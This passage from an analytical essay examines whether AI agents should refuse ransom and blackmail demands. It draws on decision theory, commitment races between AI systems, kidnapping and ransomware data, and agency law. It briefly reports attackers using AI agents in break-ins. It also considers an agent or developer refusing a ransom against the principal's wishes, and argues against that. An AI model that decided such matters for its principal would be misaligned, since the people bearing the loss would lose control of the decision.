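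Gauthier later changed his position. According to a later article by MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory counted it as rational to carry out both assurances and threats, but the revised theory in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) covers only assurances. The two differ because someone who keeps a promise to help with a neighbor's harvest in return for the neighbor's help still ends up better off than if neither had helped, while someone who carries out a failed threat ends up worse off than if they had never made it.

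A refusal that has failed to deter looks more like the threat, because the freight company does worse by following its policy than if it had never adopted one and simply paid. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's 1994 article among the forerunners of functional decision theory, but the article's view gives the company little support for refusing now.

### Binding the agent in advance

A causal reasoner can agree with much of this and still want to be an agent that refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in mechanical blackmail, a causal reasoner would pay to bind itself in advance. Suppose the freight company's agent expects one gang to consider attacking the company and to predict the agent's answer with 90% accuracy. If the agent remains free to pay, the company's expected cost is 0.9 × $500,000 = $450,000. If something makes payment impossible, the expected cost is 0.1 × $800,000 = $80,000.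 The agent should be willing to spend up to the difference, $370,000 of the company's money, to bind itself.

A causal reasoner values a binding commitment to refuse only if the commitment comes before the prediction. If a gang rehearses its demand on a copy of the agent on Sunday and the company installs a refusal rule on Monday, the rule cannot change Sunday's prediction. A causal reasoner that could write its own rule would therefore make an exception for threats based on earlier predictions. A functional reasoner wouldn't need a new rule in the first place, so it would make no such exception.

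*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, another essay from July 2026, suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. Both agree that people should bind themselves, if they can do it in time, not to pay a blackmailer who can predict what they will do. The essay proposes making a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to bind oneself to do. Somebody who keeps this commitment behaves like a functional reasoner without having to claim that each act is rational in itself. The essay accepts that whether a person could keep it when their life was at stake is a question about psychology.

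MacAskill draws a similar distinction by applying causal decision theory to characters as well as acts. Paying the blackmailer can be the right act even if it is right to be the kind of person who refuses. Someone who refuses then acts wrongly, but from a disposition they were right to have.

A developer can avoid much of the practical disagreement by writing a refusal rule before any threat arrives. Both a causal and a functional reasoner would approve of the rule if the expected threateners predict the agent's behavior well enough. The disagreement returns if the agent can reconsider the rule, because a causal reasoner will then look for a way around it as soon as a ransom note appears, much as Kavka's rational agent would decide against retaliating.

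Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants instead. A causal reasoner with enough pride would rather suffer than submit to blackmail, so refusing is the better act for it. MacIntosh similarly concludes about deterrence that a consistent theory can count carrying out a threat as rational only if it lets people first revise their aims so that carrying out the threat would serve the new ones.

In the running example, the agent's pride would have to be worth more to it than $300,000. The contractual forfeit that would make the company keep its pledge is the same amount, but pride requires no payment. The principal, however, would bear the loss caused by the agent's pride. A proud agent would refuse a gang that had attacked at random as firmly as one that had predicted its answer, and each refusal would cost the freight company an extra $300,000 on average.

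### Threateners who commit first

Refusal protects a target only if the threatener considers the target's policy, and a threatener may decide not to. Suppose the mechanical blackmailer can start the program either only against people she expects to pay or against everyone.

| | She threatens only predicted payers | She threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **The target pays** | The target loses $1,000 and she gains it | The target loses $1,000 and she gains it |
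| **The target refuses** | Neither loses anything | Each loses $1,000,000 |

A threatener who knows that the target is certain to refuse does better to threaten only targets she predicts will pay. But if the target knows that she is certain to threaten everyone, the target does better to pay. Each side therefore gains by committing first and letting the other find out.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that a race to commit first could lead advanced AI systems into disaster. The essay is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether someone deliberately made their options bad. Such agents give in to whoever commits first, so each has a motive to be first. Kokotajlo argues that they would all benefit from learning more about the world and one another before committing, but that each gains by committing early, while it knows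 less.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example of how this can go wrong. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying each other's actions takes time, both may commit before discovering that their demands total 120%. A delay before commitments became binding would let them withdraw, though they might then race to exploit the delay. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more optimistic about highly advanced systems, but its solution assumes that both parties can settle on a commitment without first modeling each other accurately enough to be vulnerable to threats.

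If a gang has committed to attacking companies regardless of how they respond, a single company's refusal cannot keep it away, so a functional reasoner pays. But if functional reasoners were known to pay such gangs, other gangs would have a reason to ignore their victims' policies too. The agent must therefore consider why this gang ignores them. The gang may have committed itself because it expected targets like this one to give in, in which case a disposition to refuse could have discouraged the commitment. Or it may attack at random because studying victims is more trouble than attacking them, in which case refusing achieves nothing. To justify refusing, the agent needs to think it more than 37.5% likely that the gang would have stayed away from a company that refuses even threats of this kind.

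The mechanical blackmailer is much more vulnerable to refusers than a ransomware gang is. She gains $1,000 from each person who pays and loses $1,000,000 on each who refuses, so threatening everyone is profitable only if more than 99.9% of people pay. A few refusers would be enough to make her check whom she was threatening, but they would make little difference to the gang in the earlier example, which needs only 10% of its victims to pay.

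## What kidnapping and ransomware show about refusal

The freight company has to look at others' experience to judge how many threats a refusal policy would deter. Some governments have refused for half a century to pay ransoms for kidnapped citizens, and ransomware victims have paid less often since 2024.

The American policy of refusing concessions to kidnappers dates from March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September held diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Within hours, after hearing the news, the terrorists killed two Americans and a Belgian. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) reports that Nixon's answer to one question became the general rule without anyone first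 reviewing the alternatives. Britain also refuses, while France, Germany and several other countries reportedly pay.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The best evidence that they do comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. Using records of politically motivated kidnappings from 1978 to 2013, they sorted the victims' countries into three groups: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly make concessions. Eight of those ten are also in the second group.

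Their model treats the monthly number of kidnappings as varying randomly around an average rate, which can jump at dates estimated from the data. It estimates how much that rate rises after kidnappers have won concessions. Between 2001 and 2013, concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over the whole period from 1978, the increase was 26% to 57%. Two of the three researchers, Brandt and Sandler, had found something similar in *Hostage taking* (2009), which compared the effects of past concessions, violent endings and deaths. Past concessions did the most to generate new kidnappings.

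The freight company's refusal policy has to deter 37.5% of threats to break even. By comparison, if paying brings 64% more kidnappings, as in the hostage results, refusing prevents 39% (0.64 / 1.64) of the kidnappings a payer would suffer.

| Period | Extra kidnappings after concessions | Share that refusing would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2013 | 64% to 87% | 39% to 47% |
| 1978–2013 | 26% to 57% | 21% to 36% |

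The estimates for the later period are just above the freight company's threshold, and those for the longer period are below it. So even researchers who favor refusal find an effect that would prevent fewer than half of the threats.

The conversion assumes that the estimates compare countries that always pay with countries that always refuse, but few countries do either. Jenkins reports that, in the study's data for 2001 to 2013, kidnappers won some concession in 10.7% of cases with American hostages, 10.4% with British hostages, and 23.8% with hostages from the ten conceding countries. Even the supposed payers conceded in fewer than a quarter of cases, so a country that always paid might see a larger effect.

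Sandler says in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) that a government that gives in is "trading one for one", because it gets one hostage back and kidnappers take roughly one more.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) came close to the opposite conclusion. The think tank compiled a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. The largest groups were Americans (225), Italians (148), French citizens (143) and Britons (137). New America found no clear evidence that refusal had made Americans less of a target, but strong evidence that it endangered those already taken. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Of the 90 Westerners in the database whom captors murdered, 55 were American or British.

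Jenkins, who began studying hostage cases for the RAND Corporation in the 1970s, also found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and later kidnappings. RAND's early work compared South American countries. Brazil released prisoners each time guerrillas seized an ambassador, and the number released rose from 15 to 40 to 70 in little more than a year. The governments of Uruguay and Argentina refused such demands, but companies in Argentina paid huge ransoms. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes this to the destruction of the guerrilla groups, which the security forces carried out with great brutality.

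### How the studies can disagree

Brandt and colleagues asked whether concessions lead to more kidnappings. New America instead asked whether countries that concede lose more citizens than countries that refuse. Suppose kidnappers take ten Americans a year while Washington refuses to pay, and would take eighteen if it paid. Suppose they also take five French citizens a year while Paris pays, and would take three if it refused. Paying then leads to many more kidnappings for both countries, yet the United States, which refuses, still loses twice as many people as France. Sandler accepts that Americans will be the leading target whatever their government does.

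The studies also count different things. Horner gives 84 American victims since 2001. Jenkins's figures, from the Global Terrorism Database, add up to 94 for 2000 to 2016, and New America counts 225 for nearly the same years, including people taken by pirates. One large attack can change a country's rank in a count of people but hardly affects a count of incidents. In another database that Jenkins describes, 22 of the Italian victims were taken in a single kidnapping in Niger.

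Raw totals also don't account for how many of each country's citizens could have been kidnapped. Relative to population, kidnappers in New America's data took Americans about a third as often as French citizens but took Britons about as often as the French, so only the American rate looks like deterrence. A better comparison would use the number of each country's citizens living or working in dangerous places, but that number is much harder to find.

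Geography may explain part of the rise in kidnappings that Brandt and colleagues attribute to ransoms. In their results, the kidnapping rate rose after 2006 for the European Union and after 2008 for the ten conceding countries. Jenkins points to anecdotal evidence that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were then active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to reach than Americans. More Europeans within reach would mean more kidnappings and more ransoms, even if the ransoms didn't encourage further kidnappings.

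Secret payments make the record even less reliable. In 1971, guerrillas in Uruguay held the British ambassador for eight months, then let him go although the government had released no prisoners. People saw this as a success for refusal, and Britain has kept to its policy of refusing ever since. Any researcher would have classified the case the same way until 2002, when a newspaper reported that a secret payment of £42,000 had bought his freedom.

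It is also somewhat unclear how ransoms would cause more kidnappings. Jenkins describes a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which found that jihadists mostly seized people opportunistically, with little regard for nationality. A ransom paid by France could still fund the next kidnapping, but the victim might be British. Refusal would then do little for the country that refuses, just as it does little for a company whose attackers cannot tell it apart from other victims.

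Even if Brandt and colleagues are right about deterrence, refusal may not prevent enough kidnappings to reduce the number of citizens a country loses. According to New America, jihadist groups failed to free 75% of their American hostages and 19% of those from the European Union. If policy explains the whole gap, refusal would have to prevent about 75% of kidnappings (1 − 0.19 / 0.75) to reduce that number. The highest estimate in the table above is 47%. Some of the gap surely reflects the jihadists' hatred of the United States, but if policy explains only half of it, refusal would still have to prevent about 60%.

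This calculation leaves out the people terrorists kill with the ransom money, and those deaths may be the better reason to refuse. Jenkins suggests expressing a ransom as the number of AK-47 rifles it would buy.

### Why kidnappers may ignore the policy

Jenkins gives three reasons why a no-concessions policy may fail to deter kidnappers. They may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may want something it does not deny them.

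Ignorance of American policy probably explains a few cases. The Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally impaired, carried out 18 of these.

It is easier to understand why attackers might not believe a refusal to pay. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing Americans held in Lebanon. As some hostages came home, the kidnappers took others to trade later. In 2014, a jihadist group in Syria released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after Qatar had negotiated with it. Everyone involved denied paying a ransom, but Qatar had reportedly brokered payments for European hostages, and speculation continued. If a company restores its files quickly from backups, other gangs may likewise assume that it paid for the decryption key.

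Jenkins considers the kidnappers' indifference to what Washington would pay the most important reason. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and most of these appear to be the work of criminals seeking money from a family or an employer. Terrorists may want publicity, a shield against bombing, or a concession from some other government. *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, a study of why insurgents take hostages, notes that a vast number of kidnappings are never followed by a demand.

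Refusing to pay ransoms may even have served the Islamic State. Briggs (2022), in *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’*, estimates that ransoms from Europeans made up only 3% to 5% of the group's income in 2013 and 2014, and suggests that killing the American and British hostages brought it more, in notoriety and recruits, than ransoms would have.

Ransomware gangs mostly want money and demand it directly from the victim, so this objection applies less to them. Their victims' refusals should be a fairer test of deterrence than hostage policy is.

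### Bans on paying ransoms

A government can try to make everyone refuse to pay. Italy recorded 487 kidnappings by criminal gangs between 1970 and 1982. It outlawed ransom payments, froze some families' bank accounts and barred Italian insurers from selling kidnap cover. Colombia also banned payments for a time, and Argentina had a ban but rarely enforced it. Jenkins found no discernible decline in kidnappings after such bans.

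Briggs concludes from the Italian and Colombian experience that bans on ransom payments do not work and create problems of their own. Families who intend to pay stop reporting kidnappings to the police, so the state cannot help them and nobody knows how common kidnapping is. Jenkins adds that Italian families who did work with the authorities could sometimes still negotiate a ransom, which suggests that the ban was not absolute in practice.

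The drop in reporting makes the results harder to interpret, but it does not suggest that the bans worked. If fewer families report kidnappings, the official count should fall even when the actual number of kidnappings stays the same. If the count still shows no clear decline, it gives no evidence of deterrence and could hide an increase.

Kidnappers can also respond to one party's refusal by turning to another. When Argentina's government would not bargain, the guerrillas turned to companies, and their demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. They could make more than $1 million from one executive, a sum that took Uruguay's guerrillas about 30 bank robberies to raise.

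The United States had more success at home without asking families to refuse. Ransom kidnapping was not uncommon in the 1920s and 1930s. After the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's infant son, Congress made it a federal crime to take a victim across state lines, penalties rose, and the FBI used ransom negotiations to trace the kidnappers. The share of kidnappers caught approached 100%, and the crime became rare even though families kept paying. Jenkins thinks that what happens to the kidnappers most strongly influences whether kidnappings continue.

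North Carolina and Florida forbid state agencies and local governments to pay ransomware demands, and Britain plans a similar rule for its public sector. Such rules could change a great deal of behavior, since Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 72% of state and local government organizations paid, more than in any other sector. Their effects can also be tested better than those of the kidnapping bans. A county in Florida and a county in Georgia may run the same software and attract the same gangs, but only the Florida county is under a ban. A researcher could isolate the ban's effect by comparing attacks on both counties before and after it took effect, using a measure that does not depend on victims reporting the attacks. If attacks fell in Florida and rose in Georgia, the ban would have moved the gangs elsewhere.

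### Fewer payments and more attacks

According to Veeam, the share of victims who paid in the extortion cases Coveware handles rose from 28% in early 2024 to 36% that spring. It then fell to 19% in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, Coveware saw a slight increase, which it regards as normal variation, and nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment.

Attacks, by contrast, increased. Many gangs run leak sites, where they name their victims and publish stolen data. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) reports 977 named victims in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,416 in the last quarter of 2025, then a record. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a new record of 2,830 for the third quarter of 2026. The table includes some of the quarters in between, using figures from Check Point Research's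 *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* (2025) and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Share of Coveware's cases that paid | Victims named on leak sites |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 28% | 977 |
| Q3 2024 | 32% | 1,270 |
| Q3 2025 | 23% | about 1,590 |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | 2,416 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | 2,122 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | 2,139 |
| Q3 2026 | just over 20% | 2,830 |

Neither column directly measures how willing victims are to refuse. In Sophos's survey, 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, close to the average for the past four years. Coveware's cases also include victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted, and only 15% of those victims paid in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose 30% of victims with locked files always pay, and 15% of victims of data theft alone. If the share of cases with locked files drops from 80% to 20%, the overall payment rate falls from 27% to 18%,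 even though victims in each group are as likely to pay as before. Some of the decline in Coveware's payment rate may come from this kind of shift.

Data from the leak sites is also distorted. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports a count by the research firm Comparitech in which victims had confirmed only 247 of 2,627 claimed attacks. One gang posted a batch of apparently old cases. Another took a ransom from a South African technology company, MIP Holdings, and later listed the company's clients as well, so one break-in produced several entries.

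Hinton (2026) points out in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* that gangs also often remove victims who pay, so a falling payment rate lengthens the lists by itself. But this effect is small. If gangs named every victim who refused and nobody else, a fall in the payment rate from 28% to 20% would raise the count from 72 to 80 per 100 attacks, or by 11%, whereas the actual count nearly tripled.

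### Testing the explanations

Attacks may have become cheaper. If the cost of an attack in the running example fell from $20,000 to $5,000, the gang would need one victim in forty to pay instead of one in ten. The payment rate that Coveware reports fell by about a third between early 2024 and mid-2026. If costs also fell by a third, each dollar spent on attacks would have stayed as profitable as before.

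There are several signs that attacks have become cheaper. Stealing data without encrypting anything saves the gang work. The security firm GuidePoint, whose figures Hinton reports, says that AI agents now carry out parts of break-ins, and cites an attacker who used hundreds of them against print-management servers. The attack reached at least 11 organizations in its first 26 seconds and 395 in all. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes the gang Akira, which attacks mid-sized companies cheaply and in large numbers. Akira usually demands less than other gangs and gets paid more often. These examples don't establish the average cost of an attack, but cheaper attacks are a plausible reason why lower payment rates have not driven gangs away.

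There are also more gangs. Check Point counted 117 active groups in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second. The ten busiest gangs' share of named victims fell from 71% in the first quarter to 49% in the third. That works out to a fall from about 1,510 victims to 1,390 for the top ten and a rise from about 620 to 1,440 for the rest, so all of the growth came from outside the top ten. This leaves open why new gangs keep entering, since they must expect to earn something. Leaked chats from The Gentlemen, one of the largest gangs, showed how little it now takes to start a successful one.

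Arrests seem to scatter ransomware gangs more than they reduce the number of attacks. After the police operation against LockBit in 2024, affiliates moved to rival gangs, and many apparently stayed there when LockBit came back. LockBit fell out of the top ten in 2026, while the total number of attacks reached a record. Jenkins's lesson from kidnapping may depend on catching the criminals, which is harder when they work from another country.

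Larger payments could make up for fewer payers. Multiplying Coveware's payment rate by the average payment gives the gangs' average takings per case.

| Quarter | Share who paid | Average payment | Average takings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 23% | about $690,000 | about $160,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $1.9 million | about $360,000 |
| Q3 2026 | just over 20% | $1.03 million | about $210,000 |

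On these figures, gangs earned more per case on average in the middle of 2026 than at the start, although a smaller share of victims paid. A few very large payments by law firms raised the second-quarter average, while the median payment halved in that quarter. In GuidePoint's much smaller caseload, average takings per case fell from $120,000 to about $66,000 in a year. The share of its clients who paid fell from 50% to 21%, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. Only about six clients paid in the later quarter, so one big settlement could have reversed that result. Larger payments probably explain why some gangs target law firms, but not why so many small gangs have appeared.

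Even a complete account of costs and takings would lack a comparison group. If payment rates had not fallen, there might have been 4,000 named victims in the third quarter of 2026 instead of 2,830. A rise in attacks can also lower the payment rate, because gangs that attack cheaply and indiscriminately reach more companies with little worth paying for.

The gang Clop has repeated much the same attack often enough that its earlier and later results can be roughly compared. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how Clop buys a secret flaw in widely used business software, steals data from as many of the software's users as it can, and extorts each of them. Its first such campaign, in early 2021, hit more than 100 organizations. Coveware estimates that about 25% of them paid, which probably earned Clop tens of millions of dollars.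 Clop had run five of these campaigns by late 2025, and Coveware thinks they no longer work as well. In the latest one, Clop had named about 71 victims by September 2026, and GuidePoint had not confirmed any payments.

Refusal has apparently cut Clop's income, but Clop has kept attacking, perhaps because one ransom can more than cover the price of the flaw it exploits. The flaw used in 2021 reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. If it cost $300,000 and one victim paid $600,000, about the average GuidePoint reports for the group ShinyHunters, Clop would take in twice what it spent on the flaw even if 99 out of 100 victims refused. The latest victims also may not have had a policy of refusing. Clop had stolen mostly engineering files, which put a company under less pressure to pay than customers' personal data would.

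If data theft stops paying, Coveware expects some gangs to go back to disrupting their victims' systems, much as Argentina's guerrillas turned from the government to companies. Gangs also punish refusal. In 2026, one group published 201 gigabytes from the Swiss train maker Stadler Rail after it rejected a demand for $12.3 million. Another published 5.7 terabytes, including citizens' personal information, after the state of Berlin publicly refused to pay $2.3 million.

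### Which conditions for deterrence have support

The best-supported claim is that concessions encourage further threats. Jenkins, who admits that the evidence here is weak, finds it better supported than the claim that refusing deters threats. Deterrence is harder to show because researchers can observe a run of kidnappings after a ransom but not the kidnappings that a refusal prevented. Some threats also have causes that the victim's policy can't affect, so refusing can at best reduce the threats a principal faces, not eliminate them.

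The claim that threateners know a victim's policy before they choose the victim is mostly an assumption. The West Point study is evidence against it for kidnappers, and gangs that break into hundreds of organizations in one sweep can hardly be checking each one's policy. The assumption is more reasonable for the gangs that, according to Coveware, study law firms' profile pages to decide which partner to call. Those gangs could also find a published refusal policy, but the history of secret ransoms gives them reason not to believe it.

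No one has tested whether enough refusals would make attacks unprofitable. Four out of five victims in Coveware's cases now refuse to pay, and attacks are still profitable. If attacks keep getting cheaper, the share of victims who must pay for them to be profitable will keep falling.

For locked files, the freight company therefore has no good basis for assuming that refusal deters three quarters of threats. It should assume almost no deterrence against a gang that attacks at random. For a gang that picks its victims, the hostage studies give a range of 21% to 47%, which includes the break-even figure of 37.5%, but they cover a different crime. The company cannot determine from this evidence whether a refusal policy for locked files would save money. For data-theft extortion, refusing is cheaper on the figures used earlier, even if it deters nobody.

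## Who may authorize a refusal the principal pays for

A refusal policy can save money overall and still harm the company that receives the ransom note. In the earlier example of ten companies that each interest one gang, refusing deters half of the gangs and saves the group $1,000,000. But each of the five companies that gangs still attack expects to lose $300,000 more than if it had paid, and can reasonably ask who had the right to decide to refuse.

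The principal, the organization that deploys the agent, the developer whose model serves many principals, the insurer and the state could all claim the right to authorize a refusal. To judge their claims, one should find out whether the people who bear the loss agreed to the policy, share its benefits, were told about it beforehand, and can opt out.

### What agency law expects

The law has rules for people who act on behalf of others. The standard American summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not a legal agent, so an AI agent owes nobody a legal duty, though the company that runs it may. The rules are still a useful standard for software that handles other people's money.

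An agent has actual authority for an act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act that way. This authority covers acts the principal has expressly mentioned and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The furniture maker's agent, which has a budget for hinges, may pay for their delivery without asking. The freight company's agent can use an account for paying invoices, but it can't reasonably infer from that access that the company wants to send $200,000 to a criminal gang.

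A principal's silence does not authorize a final refusal either. An agent can wait an hour without committing the company to anything, but telling the gang that the company will never pay may bring about the loss. Where instructions leave a gap, the agent's authority under the Restatement depends on what it could reasonably believe the principal wants, given what it knows of the principal's objectives. The Restatement also requires the agent to pass on facts the principal would want to know, which surely include a ransom note. An agent without instructions should therefore report the threat and leave the principal free to pay or refuse. Cases where it cannot reach the principal need separate rules.

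An agent has a duty to obey the principal's lawful instructions and a duty of loyalty to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. If the freight company tells its agent to make a lawful payment, the agent breaches both duties by refusing in order to discourage attacks on other companies. If the company has told it never to pay, the agent must refuse even though paying would save an expected $300,000. A human agent who objects to an instruction can resign, but may not follow their own policy instead.

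Under the Restatement, with narrow exceptions, a principal can also revoke an agent's authority even after promising not to. This lets the freight company drop a rule it comes to regret, but it also weakens the rule as a deterrent, because a gang knows that whoever gave the instruction can withdraw it. To bind itself, the company has to make a promise to an outsider, such as the contract to forfeit money if it ever pays a ransom.

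Under the Restatement, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must cover either a specific act or a specified type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A general clause allowing the agent to consider the interests of other users would probably not justify letting the freight company lose its records. A clause saying that the agent would refuse ransom demands for locked files, and what the principal could expect to lose as a result, would be more likely to justify it.

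### The principal and the people behind it

The principal itself has the best claim to authorize a refusal policy. If the freight company adopted one, it would bear the losses, benefit from any deterrence, know about the policy and be able to cancel it. The main doubt is whether it would understand what it was agreeing to.

People who support refusal often seem to consider only half of the problem. Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024), in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, asked 417 Americans whether the government should never concede to terrorist demands. Everyone read that the United States had such a policy, and some then read about one or both of its consequences. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (fully disagree) to 7 (fully agree).

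| What participants read about concessions | Average support for never conceding |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 5.50 |
| They make a safe release more likely | 4.46 |
| They encourage more abductions | 5.46 |
| Both | 4.80 |

Reading that concessions encourage abductions made almost no difference to people's support for refusing, apparently because they already believed it. Support fell by a point when they read that concessions help the hostage. These people were judging a government's decision about strangers, and a company may think harder about its own files. Still, if a setup screen explained only how refusal deters gangs, customers who had not considered what they could lose by refusing would probably agree to refuse.

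Leaving a default setting in place is weak evidence of consent. In another of these experiments, Mertes and colleagues told 829 people about a kidnapped journalist and a petition to the government. Some were asked to sign a petition for paying the ransom. Others were asked to sign one against it, and not signing counted as support for payment. The odds of supporting payment were about four times as high when support required no action. Much of this may reflect a reluctance to sign petitions, but people also tend to leave software settings unchanged. If an agent comes with refusal switched on, many of the customers who leave it on will not have chosen it.

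When the principal is an organization, somebody has to speak for it. The Restatement's duty of obedience extends to people the principal designates, so the freight company should name in advance those who can authorize a payment or a refusal. A dispatcher who has the password to the agent's console may have no right to give up the company's records.

Some of the loss may also fall on people outside the company's management. If a gang steals the drivers' medical records, the company decides whether to pay, but the drivers suffer if the records appear online. They did not agree to a refusal policy and cannot opt out of it. The agent can at least include their losses in its calculation. With the figures for data-theft extortion, payment reduces the chance of harm by only 10 percentage points. If publication would cost the drivers $400,000 on top of the company's $1,000,000, the maximum worth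 paying rises from $100,000 to $140,000, which is still below the $200,000 demand. Payment would be worthwhile only if the drivers' losses exceeded $1,000,000. If they don't, the company can use this calculation to explain its refusal to the drivers, though it still owes them a warning.

An employer that provides an agent to its staff has a weaker claim to authorize a refusal. Suppose the user with the photographs gets the agent from work, and the employer has told it never to pay blackmailers. The employer may forbid the agent to spend company money, but it has no right to risk the release of the photographs on the user's behalf. The agent should therefore tell the user about the message and let them decide how to respond.

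### A developer with many principals

A developer could make its model refuse for every user. In the earlier pool of 1,000 victims, a model that always refused for 600 of them cut the payment rate to 8% and made attacks unprofitable. But 480 of the 600 would have refused anyway, so the policy changes the decision only for the other 120, who would each lose an extra $300,000 on average in any attack that came before the gangs noticed the policy. The 400 victims who do not use the model get the same protection without that extra loss.

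If the developer let the 120 opt out, that would answer their complaint but might defeat the policy. Attacks become profitable again if more than 100 of the 1,000 victims pay, and 80 victims who do not use the model already do. The policy therefore fails if more than 20 of the 120 opt out, and the 120 have more reason to opt out than any other users.

Giving notice is easier, because one announcement can inform both the users and the gangs. A developer that kept its policy secret would deter nobody and would have no basis for claiming that its users had consented.

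OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, the two developers' published rules for their models, do not settle who may authorize an agent to refuse a threat when the principal would bear the consequences. Both give the most weight to the developer's own instructions, followed broadly by those of the business that builds on the model and then those of the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ordering the chain of command. When instructions leave gaps, OpenAI expects the model to fill in the details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

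*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) allows a business to restrict what Anthropic's model Claude does for users, but not to turn Claude against their basic interests. It also advises special caution before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) likewise told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. Paying a ransom and sending a final refusal both seem to call for checking with the principal first.

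These rules' discussion of outsiders mostly covers those who try to give the model orders. OpenAI gives the example of malicious instructions hidden in a website. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions in sources such as forwarded emails as information, not as commands. By these rules, a ransom note has no authority over the agent, but the gang only needs the agent to believe that refusing will cost the company more than paying, which may well be true. Neither the 2025 Model Spec nor the constitution has a specific rule for a third party who threatens to harm the user unless the agent concedes.

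OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes an October 2026 revision that reorganizes the rules around five values, to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Two of the values, faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, could conflict if a company facing a ransom demand wants to pay and the money would fund attacks on others. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar, so the revision probably gives a developer no new authority to refuse on a user's behalf.

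The constitution contains a form of policy-level reasoning. For requests that might help somebody do harm, Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Letting one innocent user suffer a loss because refusing protects the others would be a much larger step.

A developer has a stronger claim to control its own product than to decide for its customers. It may bar its model from sending money to extortionists, provided the model tells the principal immediately and hands over whatever the principal needs to decide. The freight company could then still pay through its bank. If the agent sent the gang a refusal, or withheld the note until the deadline passed, the developer would have made the company's decision for it.

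### An insurer that pays for refusal

An insurance contract can meet most of the conditions for consent, because the company reads the terms, agrees to them, and can go to another insurer. But the insurer's interests may differ from the company's, depending on what the contract covers. The following table gives the expected costs in the running example under two contracts.

| The insurer reimburses | Company's cost if it pays | Company's cost if it refuses | Insurer's cost if the company pays | Insurer's cost if the company refuses |
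|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the ransom only | $340,000 | $800,000 | $160,000 | $0 |
| 80% of the loss only | $260,000 | $160,000 | $240,000 | $640,000 |

Under the first contract, vetoing payment would save the insurer $160,000 and cost the company $460,000. Under the second, the insurer would want the company to pay even though the company would do better to refuse. So an agent should not take orders from an insurer just because the insurer has more experience with ransomware.

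An insurer that fully covered both the ransom and the loss would bear the whole cost of a refusal. If it insured many companies, it would also save money whenever refusal kept a gang away. Unlike the developer, it would then have good reason to choose whichever policy cost its customers least in total.

Insurance could also compensate the companies that lose by refusing. Suppose each of the ten companies pays a $300,000 premium, and the insurer covers 75% of the loss of any company that refuses a ransom and then loses its records. If we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, the $3,000,000 in premiums equals what it expects to pay the five companies that gangs attack. Those five expect to lose $500,000 each, including the premium, the same as if they had paid the ransom without insurance. The other five lose only the $300,000 premium, instead of the $500,000 that an attack would have cost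 each of them if all ten companies paid ransoms.

The contract also makes the refusal policy more credible. By the time of an attack, the company has already paid the premium. Refusing costs it another $200,000 on average, while paying the gang costs $500,000 because the insurer reimburses none of it. The company then has no reason to break its policy, and a gang that reads the contract can see this. However, a company with so much cover may spend less on backups.

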